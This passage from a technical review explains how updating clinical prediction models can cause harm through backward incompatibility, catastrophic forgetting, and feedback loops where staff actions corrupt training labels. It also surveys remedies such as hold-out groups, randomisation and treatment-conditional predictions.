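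Keeping the old version running also makes rollback, the return to an earlier version, much safer, because the hospital can check that it still works. The old version may have stopped working properly if a laboratory has since changed its codes, or it may have become inaccurate for the same reason that prompted the update. If neither version is safe, the hospital has to provide care without the model. Davis, Embí and Matheny (2024), in *Sustainable deployment of clinical prediction tools*, list disabling a model as a possible response to users' complaints, and warn that continuously learning models need scrutiny in case their performance deteriorates.

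Rolling back a model does not undo the advice it has already given. If version 4 underestimated risk for two weeks, staff have to find the patients it scored and decide whether any need to be reassessed. They can find those patients in minutes if every output includes the model's version number.

### A more accurate version that makes new mistakes

Suppose a hospital tests versions 3 and 4 of a model on the same 1,000 patients.

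| | Version 4 right | Version 4 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Version 3 right | 810 | 40 |
| Version 3 wrong | 70 | 80 |

Accuracy rises from 85% to 88%, with a 95% confidence interval for the improvement of about 1 to 5 percentage points. If the hospital had tested the two versions on separate groups of 1,000 patients, the interval would have been about 0 to 6 points, so the hospital could not have been confident of any improvement.

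But version 4 is wrong about 40 patients whom version 3 got right. If most of them are on dialysis, nurses who have learned to trust the model for dialysis patients may now miss its errors, and care could get worse even though the model is better on average. Backwards trust compatibility, an existing measure, is the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right. Here it is 810 out of 850, or 95%.

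That figure depends on the threshold for calling a patient high-risk, and some hospitals use a model only to rank patients. Ötles, Denton and Wiens (2023), in *Updating Clinical Risk Stratification Models Using Rank-Based Compatibility*, therefore count the same pairs of patients that AUROC does:

rank-based compatibility = pairs both versions rank correctly / pairs the old version ranks correctly

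The paper's example has 11 patients and 30 such pairs. The old version ranks 26 pairs correctly and the new one 28, so AUROC rises from 0.87 to 0.93. But the new version correctly ranks 25 of the 26 pairs that the old one ranked correctly, so the compatibility is 25/26, or 0.96.

A higher AUROC limits the damage without ruling it out. If AUROC rises from 0.81 to 0.85, the new version ranks 15% of pairs wrongly. At worst, the old version had ranked all of these correctly, and the new one has lost 15 of every 81 correct pairs. In general:

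compatibility ≥ (old AUROC + new AUROC − 1) / old AUROC

Developers can also train a model to avoid such losses by adding a penalty for each pair that the old version ranked correctly and the new one does not. Ötles and colleagues tried this with models that predict death in hospital, using a public database of intensive care records. In one typical setting, compatibility rose from 0.947 to 0.966, while AUROC fell by 0.009, which was within the margin of error. They did not test whether doctors notice the difference or make better decisions because of it. The measure also counts every pair equally, so a hospital should look at which patients the new version gets wrong as well as how many.

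### Catastrophic forgetting

Sometimes an update destroys much of what a model had learned, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. A neural network uses the same weights for many kinds of patient, and further training changes those weights to reduce the error on the new cases. If a hospital retrains an image-reading model only on scans from its new machine, errors on scans from the old machine don't affect the training. The model may become useless for the old machine's scans while its accuracy on the new ones improves. The same could happen to a model that learns continuously through the summer and is then used in December on its first flu patients in months.

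*A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* warns that a language model is at high risk of forgetting what it learned earlier when developers retrain all of its weights on a small set of orthopaedic records. It also discourages retraining any healthcare model without human supervision. A fixed test set can reveal forgetting before the new version goes live, but only if it includes data from older machines and from less common types of patients.

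Mixing old cases into every update helps prevent it. The Oslo team kept its earlier training data when it added new scans, and the Perth researchers retrained on every past visit. In Perth, however, the old data may have slowed the model's response to recent changes. Feng and colleagues' method offers another protection, since the original model stays intact and can regain its influence.

### Different advice on different dates and at different hospitals

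Even a successful update can lead to different advice for identical patients. Suppose a hospital treats anyone whose estimated risk is at least 10%, and an update lowers the estimate for one kind of patient from 10.4% to 9.6%. Such a patient who comes in the day before the update gets the treatment, but an identical patient who comes in the day after does not.

The philosophers Hatherley and Sparrow (2022) argue in *Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems* that such changes make it hard for doctors to know how far to trust a model or to explain its advice. They accept that medicine changes anyway and practices differ between hospitals, but think software may change faster than doctors can adapt. They see little problem for informed consent when a model only advises a doctor, since doctors rarely tell patients which software they used. If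 the software helps deliver the treatment, as in robotic surgery, patients may need to know that its risks have changed since their last visit.

This objection is stronger against continuous learning than against a yearly update that doctors hear about in advance. Locking the model does not treat patients equally either. The locked copy in Perth would have given the same patient the same answer in 2018 and 2022, but its answers were less reliable by 2022.

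Differences between hospitals are harder to justify. *Machine Learning–Based Prediction Models for Different Clinical Risks in Different Hospitals* describes a product that trains a separate model on each hospital's records. A patient who moves between these hospitals may get different risk estimates, and both could be right if the hospitals provide different care. But Hatherley and Sparrow point out that one hospital's model may stop improving while the others get better, leaving its patients with worse advice.

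Hospitals could avoid this with federated learning, which trains one shared model without moving patients' records between sites. But a shared model may be less accurate for a hospital with unusual patients, and Hatherley and Sparrow worry that the lower accuracy would mostly affect minorities. Some uses require a single fixed version. Jenkins and colleagues give the example of audits that compare hospitals after adjusting for how ill their patients were. If the hospitals used different versions, a difference between the models could be mistaken for a difference in care.

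## A mortality model retrained on its own mistakes

When a feedback loop makes a model look better than it is, retraining can reinforce the model's mistakes. If a model in intensive care wrongly predicts that a patient will die, staff may replace treatment with palliative care, which relieves symptoms but does not try to cure. The patient then dies, so a case that should have been labeled a survival is labeled a death (label inversion), and the next version of the model learns that such patients die. Adam, Chang and colleagues simulated this loop at the University of Toronto in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (2020).

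### How the simulation turns survivors into deaths

The researchers used the records of 31,269 patients who spent at least two days in intensive care at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston between 1996 and 2019. About 10% of them died. The models predicted death from 47 inputs, including vital signs and laboratory results from the first 48 hours.

The researchers trained each model on part of the data and set its threshold so that it wrongly flagged a chosen share of survivors (the false positive rate), in most tests 20%. They then repeated these steps for each new batch of patients:

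1. The model predicts whether each patient will die.
2. For each survivor it wrongly flagged, the software draws at random whether the staff trust the prediction. At 50% trust, they do so half the time.
3. If they trust it, the software changes the recorded outcome from survival to death. All other outcomes stay the same.
4. The researchers update the model on the altered records.
5. They reset the threshold so that the false positive rate in the records is 20% again.

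Only false positives, where the model wrongly predicts death, change the record. If the model wrongly predicts survival, the patient gets treatment and dies, as would have happened without the model.

In a hypothetical batch of 1,000 patients, 900 would survive with treatment and 100 would die regardless. The model flags 180 of the 900 (20%) and 70 of the 100 as likely to die. At 50% trust, clinicians withhold treatment from half of the flagged patients, so 90 of the 180 who would have survived are recorded as deaths.

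| | With treatment for all | In the record |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 100 | 190 |
| Survivors | 900 | 810 |
| Flagged patients who died | 70 of 250 (28%) | 160 of 250 (64%) |
| Sensitivity | 70% | 84% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 11% |

The model has caused 90 additional deaths, yet its recorded sensitivity and false positive rate have both improved. In this batch, 64% of flagged patients died instead of 28%, so a model refitted on it would predict a higher risk of death for similar patients.

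Resetting the threshold can add to the harm. The recorded false positive rate is now 11%, so to return it to 20% the hospital lowers the threshold until the model flags 162 of the 810 recorded survivors. With the 90 who died, that makes 252 of the 900 patients who could have lived, a true false positive rate of 28%. If the model's ranking of patients stays the same and the hospital looks only at the latest batch, each round follows the formula:

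next true rate = 0.2 + 0.8 × trust × current true rate

| Updates | True rate at 50% trust | True rate at full trust |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 28% | 36% |
| 2 | 31% | 49% |
| 5 | 33% | 74% |

The rate levels off at one third at 50% trust, but at full trust it approaches 100% and the model eventually flags everyone. The real simulation also used the original training data to reset the threshold, which would slow the rise. When Adam and colleagues left the threshold fixed, the loop got worse, presumably because the predicted risks kept rising.

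### What happened over repeated updates

In a logistic regression updated 50 times on patients in shuffled order, the actual false positive rate kept rising while the AUROC stayed stable. The updates raised the predicted risks and calibration got worse, but the ranking of patients by risk changed little.

AUROC did fall in another test, which used random forests and followed the patients year by year. The researchers trained one model on the first two years of data and then locked it, and they updated another every year. The updated model had a much higher AUROC than the locked one without the feedback loop, but the locked model did better when the loop was present. A hospital with such a loop would lose accuracy to drift if it never retrained its model, and would lose more if it retrained.

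When there was a feedback loop, models updated only on recent patients fared worst. Adam and colleagues found that a small adjustment using only the latest batch and a full refit using only the past year both raised the false positive rate faster than updates that included the original training data. The original records date from before the model could influence anyone's care, so they dilute the false deaths. Other researchers had recommended refitting on the past year for this same hospital as the best defence they had found against drift, because such a model adapted fastest after a change of record system in 2008.

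Harm grew considerably more slowly when the simulated clinicians trusted the model less. The team tested trust levels from 50% to 100% and clinician error rates from 1% to 20%. The clinicians' error rate had little effect on the results, so the model's errors mattered much more.

In a more realistic version, the simulated staff trusted the model less when it wrongly flagged more survivors. If it wrongly flagged 30% of them, the staff followed it 70% of the time. This helped with XGBoost, a method that builds decision trees in sequence, but not with random forests. The staff judged the model by its errors on the original training data. As the random forest's threshold rose, those errors became rarer, so the staff trusted the model more even as it got worse on new patients. A real hospital could make the same mistake if it relied only on a frozen test set.

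### Detecting the loop and discarding records

Adam and colleagues propose a statistical test for a sudden rise in sensitivity after a model goes live, such as the rise from 70% to 84% in the example. For a model trained on 1,000 patients, the test detected the loop after 20 to 440 new patients, before the actual false positive rate had risen noticeably. For a model trained on only 100, it needed 30 or 40 new patients, but in one case the actual false positive rate had already risen from 20% to 46%. These experiments used shuffled data, which removes drift over time. In a real hospital, sensitivity could also rise because the patients who die have become easier to recognise.

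The team then tried three ways of removing false deaths before each update. The simplest was to discard every patient the model had flagged. Another was to estimate how many extra deaths the record contained and discard that many at random. The last was to discard the flagged patients whose predicted risk was closest to the threshold, on the theory that those predictions were most likely to be wrong.

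Discarding every flagged patient worked best, coming closest to an ideal method based on exact knowledge of which death labels were false. Random removal was nearly as good, and removing borderline cases was the least effective. But discarding flagged patients also improved the AUROC when there was no feedback loop, so some of its success may be specific to this dataset.

This remedy also loses a lot of information. In the example, it would remove 250 patients and leave 720 survivors and 30 deaths, a death rate of 4%. The model would learn nothing new about the patients it considers most at risk. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests a milder version, which gives less statistical weight to outcomes that earlier predictions may have influenced.

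### Which models suffer most

Adam, Chang and colleagues followed up with *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (2022), which examined the design choices that make the loop stronger. They used neural networks of several sizes on the Boston data and assumed that staff always follow the model.

Developers often choose the threshold with the best F1 score, which here combines sensitivity with the share of flagged patients who die. On these data, that threshold had a false positive rate of 19%. A stricter threshold had a lower F1 score at first but a false positive rate of 9%. After 2002, the models with the stricter threshold had a higher AUROC on average. The paper recommends simulating several updates before launch and choosing the threshold that performs best over all of them. If there are too few data for that, it recommends the lowest false positive rate that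 is still clinically useful.

Staff scepticism limited the model's deterioration more than a stricter threshold that prevented the same number of false deaths. A model with a 20% false positive rate deteriorated less when staff followed half of its errors than a model with a 10% rate did when staff followed all of them. A stricter threshold removes only borderline errors, while staff who overrule the model at random also catch some of its high-confidence errors.

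Larger networks were more vulnerable to the loop. The largest network eventually outperformed a logistic regression when there was no loop, but it deteriorated much faster with the loop and a 20% false positive rate, because a flexible model can learn the pattern of the false deaths in detail. Standard techniques against overfitting reduced the damage substantially. Updating more often made no significant difference when each update used all past data, but it did more harm when the model learned only from a moving window of recent patients.

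The team also tested more complex methods that try to identify individual wrong labels. These methods could find labels the researchers had changed at random, at least on an easier dataset about incomes. They had much more trouble finding labels changed by the loop, because those errors follow patterns the model has learned. Discarding every flagged patient again worked best.

A silent run cannot reveal this problem, because staff do not act on the model's predictions. Adam and colleagues suggest asking clinicians to write down their own prognosis for a random sample of patients, both before and immediately after seeing the model's. The hospital could then measure how much the model influences them and, when retraining it, leave out patients whose predictions seem unreliable.

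### Patients refused ECMO

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that rations ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to a patient's blood outside the body. The hospital refuses ECMO to anyone whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%. A model trained on records from 2015 to 2020 predicts a 9% chance of survival for a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant. The hospital therefore refuses ECMO to such patients from 2020 to 2025, and they die. When it retrains the model on records from those years, the predicted chance drops to 0%.

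That 0% might be accurate for patients who do not get ECMO. But the doctor needs to know the chance of survival with ECMO, and the new records contain no transplant patients who had it. If ECMO improves enough to save 20% of such patients, the hospital will not find out. *Self-fulfilling prophecies and machine learning in resuscitation science* (2022) describes how such loops can begin when a decision that was right at first becomes self-fulfilling as medicine advances.

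The example also depends on the hospital treating a low chance of survival as a sign that ECMO would not help. Balcarcel and colleagues point out that this holds for some patients, such as those with end-stage heart failure who cannot have a heart transplant, but others may benefit from ECMO despite a high risk of death.

### How a harmful model can gain accuracy

Even an accurate model that is never retrained can cause this kind of harm. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical cancer centre that wants to give palliative radiotherapy to fewer dying patients because of its side effects. The centre builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate, then gives radiotherapy only to patients with slow-growing tumours, who live longest. But fast-growing tumours respond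 better to radiation, so the centre is treating the wrong patients.

Suppose there are 100 patients of each type. These survival figures are invented:

| Alive after six months | Everyone treated | Only slow tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing tumour | 60% | 60% |
| Fast-growing tumour | 40% | 20% |
| AUROC of the model | 0.60 | 0.71 |

Twenty more patients die within six months, and the AUROC rises because the two groups' outcomes are now further apart. A reviewer who looked only at AUROC would conclude the launch had gone well.

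The paper proves that this can happen in a simple setting, where the model uses one yes-or-no feature, doctors previously treated either everyone or no one, and the mix of patients stays the same. In numerical experiments with ordinary treatment effects, some harmful models gained more than 0.1 in AUROC. The proof does not cover the many real models that use dozens of inputs and replace decisions that already varied between patients.

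The model's calibration gets worse, since it predicts 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 20% survive. In the same simple setting, van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a well-calibrated model stays calibrated after launch only if it changes no treatment that affects the outcome. A reviewer could easily mistake the miscalibration for ordinary drift and refit the model. The refitted model would correctly predict 20%, and the only sign of the harm would be gone. The researchers would prefer randomised trials in which only some caregivers have the model.

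### Evidence from real care

Adam and colleagues describe their 2020 simulation as a worst case, and it makes a very strong assumption about clinicians. In the worked example, 180 of the 250 flagged patients (72%) would survive with treatment. An intensive care unit seems very unlikely to withdraw treatment from half of those 180 because of a model that is wrong so often, especially as families usually take part in the decision. A more accurate model would make fewer such errors, but staff might be more likely to believe them.

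No published study appears to have documented the whole loop in a hospital, from a wrong prediction of death to a model retrained on the result. This may be partly because hospitals seldom retrain their models. *Implementation and Updating of Clinical Prediction Models*, a systematic review, found that models in use often lack an updating strategy. The closest study of a live system, *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment* (Colacci, Adam and colleagues, 2025), examined the reverse loop, in which staff prevent the predicted outcome. It followed 100 alerts from a tool that predicts deterioration on the wards of a Toronto hospital.

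The errors are also hard to find. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* describes a man in a coma after a cardiac arrest, whose doctors expect severe brain damage and agree with the family to stop life support. If the prognosis was wrong, doctors are unlikely to find out, because he dies after life support stops. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* adds that correct predictions cause a similar problem. If doctors stop treating 100 patients and all die, no one can tell from the deaths whether 20 could have lived or none.

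The evidence about doctors' own predictions is better. *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest* (Elmer, Coppler and colleagues, 2025) covers 2,391 patients who came to one centre in Pittsburgh in a coma after a cardiac arrest. Of these, 1,431 died in circumstances that left their chances of recovery uncertain. Doctors had withdrawn life support from 867 of them because they expected a poor neurological outcome, and the other 564 died from organ failure or another arrest. The researchers asked 38 experts, in groups of three or four, to estimate each patient's chance of waking and leaving hospital alive if life support had continued.

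| Estimated chance of recovery | At least one expert | All experts |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1% | 913 (64%) | 227 (16%) |
| At least 10% | 203 (14%) | 18 (1%) |

The paper emphasises the 64%, but the typical estimate was a chance of 1% or less, which is very small. The experts also knew that the patients had died, and no one can check their answers. Still, for some of these patients the recorded death is probably a poor guide to what continued treatment would have achieved. More careful decisions may reduce the problem. The hospital in *Prognostic value of ‘late’ electroencephalography recordings in patients with cardiopulmonal resuscitation* combined several tests and usually waited at least a week before withdrawing support. Some of its patients stayed on treatment despite poor test results, and none of them made an unexpected recovery in long-term follow-up.

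Deaths like those in Pittsburgh can make a model's predictions more pessimistic. In *Time to Awakening and Self-Fulfilling Prophecies after Cardiac Arrest*, Elmer, Kurz and colleagues (2023) trained two kinds of model on data from comatose patients, in a study of 1,254 people at two US centres. For the first, they counted everyone who died after withdrawal of life support as someone who would never have woken. For the second, they treated those patients' outcomes as unknown from the moment of withdrawal. The first kind gave systematically more pessimistic predictions for patients whose doctors were likely to withdraw support. The second kind's predictions may be too optimistic, since doctors tend to withdraw support from the patients with the worst prospects.

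The Toronto simulation probably started from records with the same flaw. Most deaths in intensive care follow a decision to limit or withdraw treatment, so some of the Boston deaths that Adam and colleagues used as true outcomes may have resulted from a doctor's mistaken prognosis.

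## Intensive care models retrained on outcomes they helped prevent

The loop in the Toronto simulation began with wrong predictions of death, but correct predictions can also spoil the next model's training data. If doctors save a patient after a correct warning of death, the patient's worrying vital signs can end up labeled as a survival, just as a correct sepsis alert can leave them labeled "no sepsis". Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, call this a self-negating loop, as opposed to a self-fulfilling one.

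The feedback loop is a form of concept drift caused by the model itself. The usual remedy, retraining on recent patients, can make the predictions more misleading.

### Forty-five deaths missing from the training data

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, simulated this feedback loop with records from Mount Sinai's hospitals in New York and Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston. They define the effective intervention rate as the share of a model's correct warnings that staff act on and thereby reverse the recorded outcome (a "label inversion"), usually from death to survival. At a rate of 50%, half of the flagged patients who would otherwise have died survive because staff acted on the warning.

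Suppose 1,000 patients enter intensive care, and 100 of them would die without the model. The model flags 90 of those 100, along with 450 of the 900 who would survive anyway.

| In the record | No one acts on warnings | Half of the flagged deaths prevented | All flagged deaths prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 100 | 55 | 10 |
| Flagged patients who died | 90 of 540 | 45 of 540 | 0 of 540 |
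| Unflagged patients who died | 10 of 460 | 10 of 460 | 10 of 460 |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 82% | 0% |
| Specificity | 50% | 48% | 45% |
| AUROC of the flag | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.23 |

If staff saved half of the 90 patients the model correctly flagged, the training data would contain 45 fewer deaths, and the model would look worse on every measure that uses the flagged patients' outcomes. If they saved all 90, the only deaths left would be the ten the model missed, and its AUROC would be far below chance.

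Vaid and colleagues reset the threshold after each update to keep the model's sensitivity at 90%. With 55 recorded deaths, the model would have to flag about 50 of them, including four or five it used to miss. Those patients had fairly low risk scores, so the model would also have to flag many more survivors with similar scores. This helps explain why specificity fell much more than AUROC in the simulation.

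### The Mount Sinai simulation

The final version of the study, published in *Annals of Internal Medicine* in 2023, covers 130,000 intensive care admissions. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* reports its main results as relative losses, while the preprint gives absolute figures.

| Scenario | Relative loss, published study | Absolute change, preprint |
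|---|---|---|
| Mortality model retrained once | 9% to 39% of specificity | Specificity from 0.44 to 0.27 |
| New mortality model built after a kidney injury model was in use | 8% to 15% of specificity | Specificity from 0.63 to 0.58 or 0.54 |
| Mortality and kidney injury models used together | 1% to 28% of effective accuracy | Mortality from 0.49 to 0.35, kidney injury from 0.45 to 0.33, at the highest rate tested |

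For the retraining test, the researchers divided the Boston records into ten periods. They trained a model on one period, changed some outcomes in the next as if staff had used the model, then retrained it and repeated the process. Specificity fell from 0.44 to 0.27, so the model flagged 73 of every 100 survivors instead of 56. AUROC fell from 0.82 to 0.74. Most of the decline came in the first one or two updates, after which performance roughly levelled off. The retrained models also tended to underestimate risk.

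These losses occurred at an effective intervention rate of only 5%, which seems too low to cause them alone. In the example above, it would turn four or five deaths into survivals. The simulation also assumed that staff neglect some patients who the model correctly predicted would survive, and it changed the outcome for 1% of patients with such predictions from survival to death. That would add four or five deaths in the example, all among patients who looked unlikely to die, which makes a sensitivity of 90% much harder to reach.

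Neglect may therefore account for a good part of the loss. Averaged over all the updates, specificity fell from 0.60 to 0.48 at a rate of 5%, and only a little further, to 0.41, at 50%. Vaid and colleagues write that retraining can impair a model even when there is little or no neglect, but their main figures include it. They also left earlier label inversions in place when they evaluated the retrained models, so some of the measured loss may come from altered test labels rather than worse predictions.

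The kidney scenario shows how one model can affect another that has not been built yet. Acute kidney injury can lead to death, so a model that helps doctors prevent the injury also prevents some deaths. The Mount Sinai data for the new mortality model contained 1,074 deaths, of which 404 came within 72 hours of a kidney injury. A rate of 5% removed 18 of those deaths, and a rate of 50% removed 185. Even at 50%, the new model's AUROC fell only from 0.86 to 0.83, so a developer who checked only AUROC could easily miss the problem.

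Software that only makes diagnoses can have a similar effect. If a program that detects bleeding in the brain gets patients with bleeds treated sooner, a mortality model trained on their records will learn that bleeds are less deadly, even though the program does not change whether a patient had a bleed when the scan was taken.

In the last scenario, two models assess the same patient at the same time. If a doctor acts on the kidney warning, the patient's condition changes, and the mortality prediction made an hour earlier may no longer apply. The simulation counted that prediction as invalid. When staff acted on 10% of correct warnings, 141 of 23,053 mortality predictions became invalid, and when they acted on 75%, 6,962 did. Effective accuracy is the share of all predictions that are both valid and correct, so much of the loss comes from counting these predictions as invalid. In practice,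 a bag of fluid might change a patient's risk of death very little. Still, Vaid and colleagues sensibly recommend running every relevant model again after a major change in treatment.

### Why a successful model can look worse at review

In the example, a reviewer who compared the model's results with those from before launch would see sensitivity fall from 90% to 82% and the share of flagged patients who died drop by half. The reviewer could easily mistake both changes for drift, even though 45 more patients survived.

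In *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) tested how large this illusion can become. They left a published model that predicts deterioration in hospital unchanged and simulated extra treatment for patients it had flagged but nobody had treated. This treatment sometimes prevented the bad outcome. As it became more frequent and more effective, the model's measured AUROC fell from 0.86 to as low as 0.24. Van Amsterdam and colleagues showed that a harmful model can gain accuracy, and also that a fall in discrimination after launch may mean the model is helping patients.

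A reviewer can start with the patients the model did not flag. Ansari and colleagues show that these patients' outcomes stay the same as long as the model affects care only through its alerts, so the table has ten deaths among 460 unflagged patients in every column. If the number rose to 20, better treatment of flagged patients could not explain it. The model might be missing more cases, the patients might be sicker, or staff might be neglecting people without an alert.

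Balcarcel and colleagues recommend measuring how consistently clinicians follow a model's advice. If they usually follow it and deaths among flagged patients fall, the model may be succeeding, though a milder flu season could have the same effect. If they ignore it, any improvement must have another cause.

The reviewer should also look for faults in the data. *Validation is not enough* followed four clinical AI systems in one large healthcare organisation without retraining them or changing their thresholds. Calibration drifted in all four, often before discrimination changed noticeably. The decline was more strongly associated with missing or late data than with changes in the patients. Successful treatment does not usually delay laboratory results, so a rise in missing values suggests that the model itself has got worse. But the study did not examine whether the systems had improved patients'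 outcomes, so successful warnings may have caused part of the decline.

*Actions Have Consequences* (2026) proposes intervention testing as a way to detect the feedback loop in cases where the outcome depends on the prediction as well as on the patient.

### Estimating how many deaths the model prevented

If the hospital knows how well the treatment works, it can estimate what would have happened without the model. In a simple version of Ansari and colleagues' method, the calculation is:

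deaths prevented = extra patients treated × reduction in risk from treatment

Suppose staff treated 100 of every 1,000 patients before the model's launch and 250 afterwards, and treatment lowers recipients' risk of death by 30 percentage points. The 150 extra treatments prevented 150 × 0.30 = 45 deaths. The reviewer adds these to the 45 recorded deaths among flagged patients, which gives 90 deaths among 540 flagged patients. Sensitivity returns to 90 of 100, so the model has not deteriorated.

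The answer is only as accurate as the estimate of the treatment's effect. If the real reduction in risk was 20 points, the treatment prevented 30 deaths, and only 75 of the flagged patients would have died without the model. The reviewer would then overrate the model. The error is small when a model changes who gets a treatment without increasing the number of patients treated, as can happen when an intensive care unit is always full.

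The method worked well in a simulation of one million patients and 100 clinicians, but the simulated clinicians' treatment decisions did not depend on anything only they could see. Real doctors notice when a patient looks grey or confused and treat such patients more often. A treatment can then look less effective than it is, because the people who received it were sicker in ways the database does not show. The method also covers only one prediction per patient, whereas many hospital models update their scores throughout the stay.

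### Recording and excluding treated patients

Vaid and colleagues want hospitals to record when staff act on a prediction. Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* also calls for a system to track the patients affected. A log of alerts is not enough, because a doctor may ignore an alert or may have already decided on the treatment.

With such records, developers can leave the affected patients out of the training data. In the example, if staff acted on 150 warnings, developers would still have 850 patients. Without the records, they might have to exclude all 540 flagged patients, leaving 460, ten of whom died. Excluding flagged patients was the most effective remedy in the Toronto simulations but was less effective here. In the retraining test, the remedies mostly restored the model's precision but not its specificity. In the kidney scenario, they made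 no noticeable difference at high intervention rates.

Another option is to keep these patients and add an input that shows whether staff acted on an earlier prediction. In the simulations, models tended to rely too heavily on that input, and retrained models then did worse on new patients. Adding the treatment itself as an input can also make predictions worse. Doctors give the strongest treatments to the sickest patients, so the model may associate treatment with danger and predict a higher risk for patients the treatment helped.

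### Patients who get no score

A hospital could also collect outcomes that the model hasn't influenced by withholding its scores from a random group of patients, then retrain only on that group. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022) argue for such hold-out groups in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*. One of their examples is a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure during pregnancy. Women with high scores can take aspirin, which lowers the risk. If developers refit the score on these women's outcomes, it will underestimate the risk for similar women, who may then not be given aspirin. Doctors would still prescribe aspirin in a hold-out group, but without seeing the score.

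Retraining on patients who were scored but not treated is not enough. Doctors probably had reasons for not treating them, so these patients differ from those who were treated.

Simply retraining on everyone may eventually produce a stable model, but a stable model can still lead doctors to undertreat patients. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues describe a person whose risk of heart disease is 50% if untreated and 10% if fully treated. After repeated updates, a model might settle on a prediction of 30%. Doctors respond with a milder treatment, which brings the person's actual risk to 30%. The model then looks perfectly calibrated, even though the person needed the full treatment.

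A larger hold-out group leaves more people without a score but reduces the harm from errors in the score everyone else gets. Suppose 10,000 people will need the score before the next update, each person who gets no score suffers 1 unit of harm, and a score trained on n held-out people causes each remaining person 100/n units of harm through its errors.

| Size of hold-out group | Harm to the group | Harm to everyone else | Total |
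|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 900 | 1,900 |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 100 | 5,100 |

The best size here is 1,000, or 10% of the population. With a million people it would be 10,000, or 1%, so the method suits a national screening programme much better than a single intensive care unit. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, the total harm grows no faster than N^(2/3), where N is the population size. Any method that leaves a lasting bias in the scores does harm in proportion to N, so it does worse once the population is large enough. The proof assumes that risks change gradually, but a new drug or a pandemic could easily change them suddenly.

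One objection to withholding scores from a hold-out group is that doctors should use whatever would help their patient. Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, reply that without such a group, the scores eventually become less accurate for everyone. Patients in the group can still have any treatment, and their doctors still assess them. But a patient who would have been diagnosed earlier with the score gains little from knowing that future patients will benefit.

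Consent would answer part of the objection, but a model trained on volunteers may be less accurate for groups that rarely volunteer. Hospitals could instead withhold the score from whole clinics or regions chosen at random. Everyone at a clinic would then get the same care, but that care would depend on where they live. Chislett and colleagues accept that withholding scores without consent could damage trust in the health system.

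They conclude that whether a hold-out group is ethical depends on the model. It is easier to defend, they argue, for SPARRA, a Scottish model that predicts a person's risk of emergency admission over the next year, because the harm is unlikely to be immediate and doctors consider many things besides the score. For the Epic Sepsis Model, they call withholding scores a "gross violation" of research ethics, since the patients are already very ill and a delay could kill them. That argument is strong if the warning is known to help. The benefit was still uncertain when MetroHealth randomly withheld Epic's warning from some emergency patients, so neither group was clearly worse off in advance. The best time for a hospital to collect clean data is therefore at launch, before staff come to depend on the model.

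### Randomising the treatment

A trial can also randomise the treatment that follows a prediction. Michigan Medicine did this to find out whether Epic's readmission model was better than the LACE index, the simpler score it already used. It took 1,518 patients who were going home and randomly assigned some to get check-in calls meant to prevent readmission. The patients who weren't called provide a fair test because the calls could not have changed their outcomes.

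Using only those patients wastes more than half of the data. Chen, Sjoding and Wiens (2025), in *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention*, found a way to use both groups. They estimate each patient's chance of readmission without a call, and how much a call would change it. They then reweight the patients who got calls so that the group resembles one in which nobody was called. The ordinary method needed more than 1,000 trial patients to have an 80% chance of detecting Epic's modest advantage, while the weighted method needed about 200. The result depends on good estimates of the calls' effect, which are hard to get from so few patients.

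Trials can still be too slow for a model that changes often. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, a 2026 review of trial designs, notes that a trial usually takes at least a year, by which time developers may have replaced the model. It also warns that changing the definition of sepsis mid-trial would make the results extremely hard to interpret. This seems too pessimistic, since researchers could apply one definition to both groups throughout. Balcarcel and colleagues suggest randomising whole units or hospitals, which also suits models that change how a team works.

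### Predicting the outcome under a stated treatment

All these problems arise partly because a predicted risk of 20% doesn't specify which treatment it assumes. It could mean 20% if doctors do nothing, or 20% with the care that similar patients usually received. Balcarcel and colleagues recommend models that state the treatment. In an invented example, such a model might predict that a patient with sepsis has a 30% risk of dangerously low blood pressure without early fluids and steroids, and a 12% risk with them. These two predictions would help a doctor more than a single risk because they also show the expected benefit of treatment.

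A retrained intensive care model can learn from patients it helped to save. If doctors responded early to a patient's falling blood pressure, that patient enters the training data as someone who survived with treatment, so falling blood pressure does not look harmless in the data.

The risk without treatment is hard to estimate when doctors treat most of the sickest patients. One method gives extra weight to the few they did not treat. If doctors treat 80% of patients with a certain set of signs, each untreated patient counts as 1 ÷ 0.20 = 5 patients and so represents four treated patients as well. This works only if the database contains everything that influenced both the treatment decision and the outcome. Chislett and colleagues doubt that any part of the health system yet records enough about treatments and the reasons for them.

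The method also fails if a hospital follows its model too strictly. If staff treat every patient with a predicted risk above 15%, there are no untreated patients above 15% to give extra weight to. The hospital could instead randomise treatment for patients close to the threshold, for whom doctors are least certain that treatment does more good than harm. That would provide some clean data without withholding treatment from the patients most likely to die, although it would reveal little about their risk.

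## AI-written notes as training data for later models

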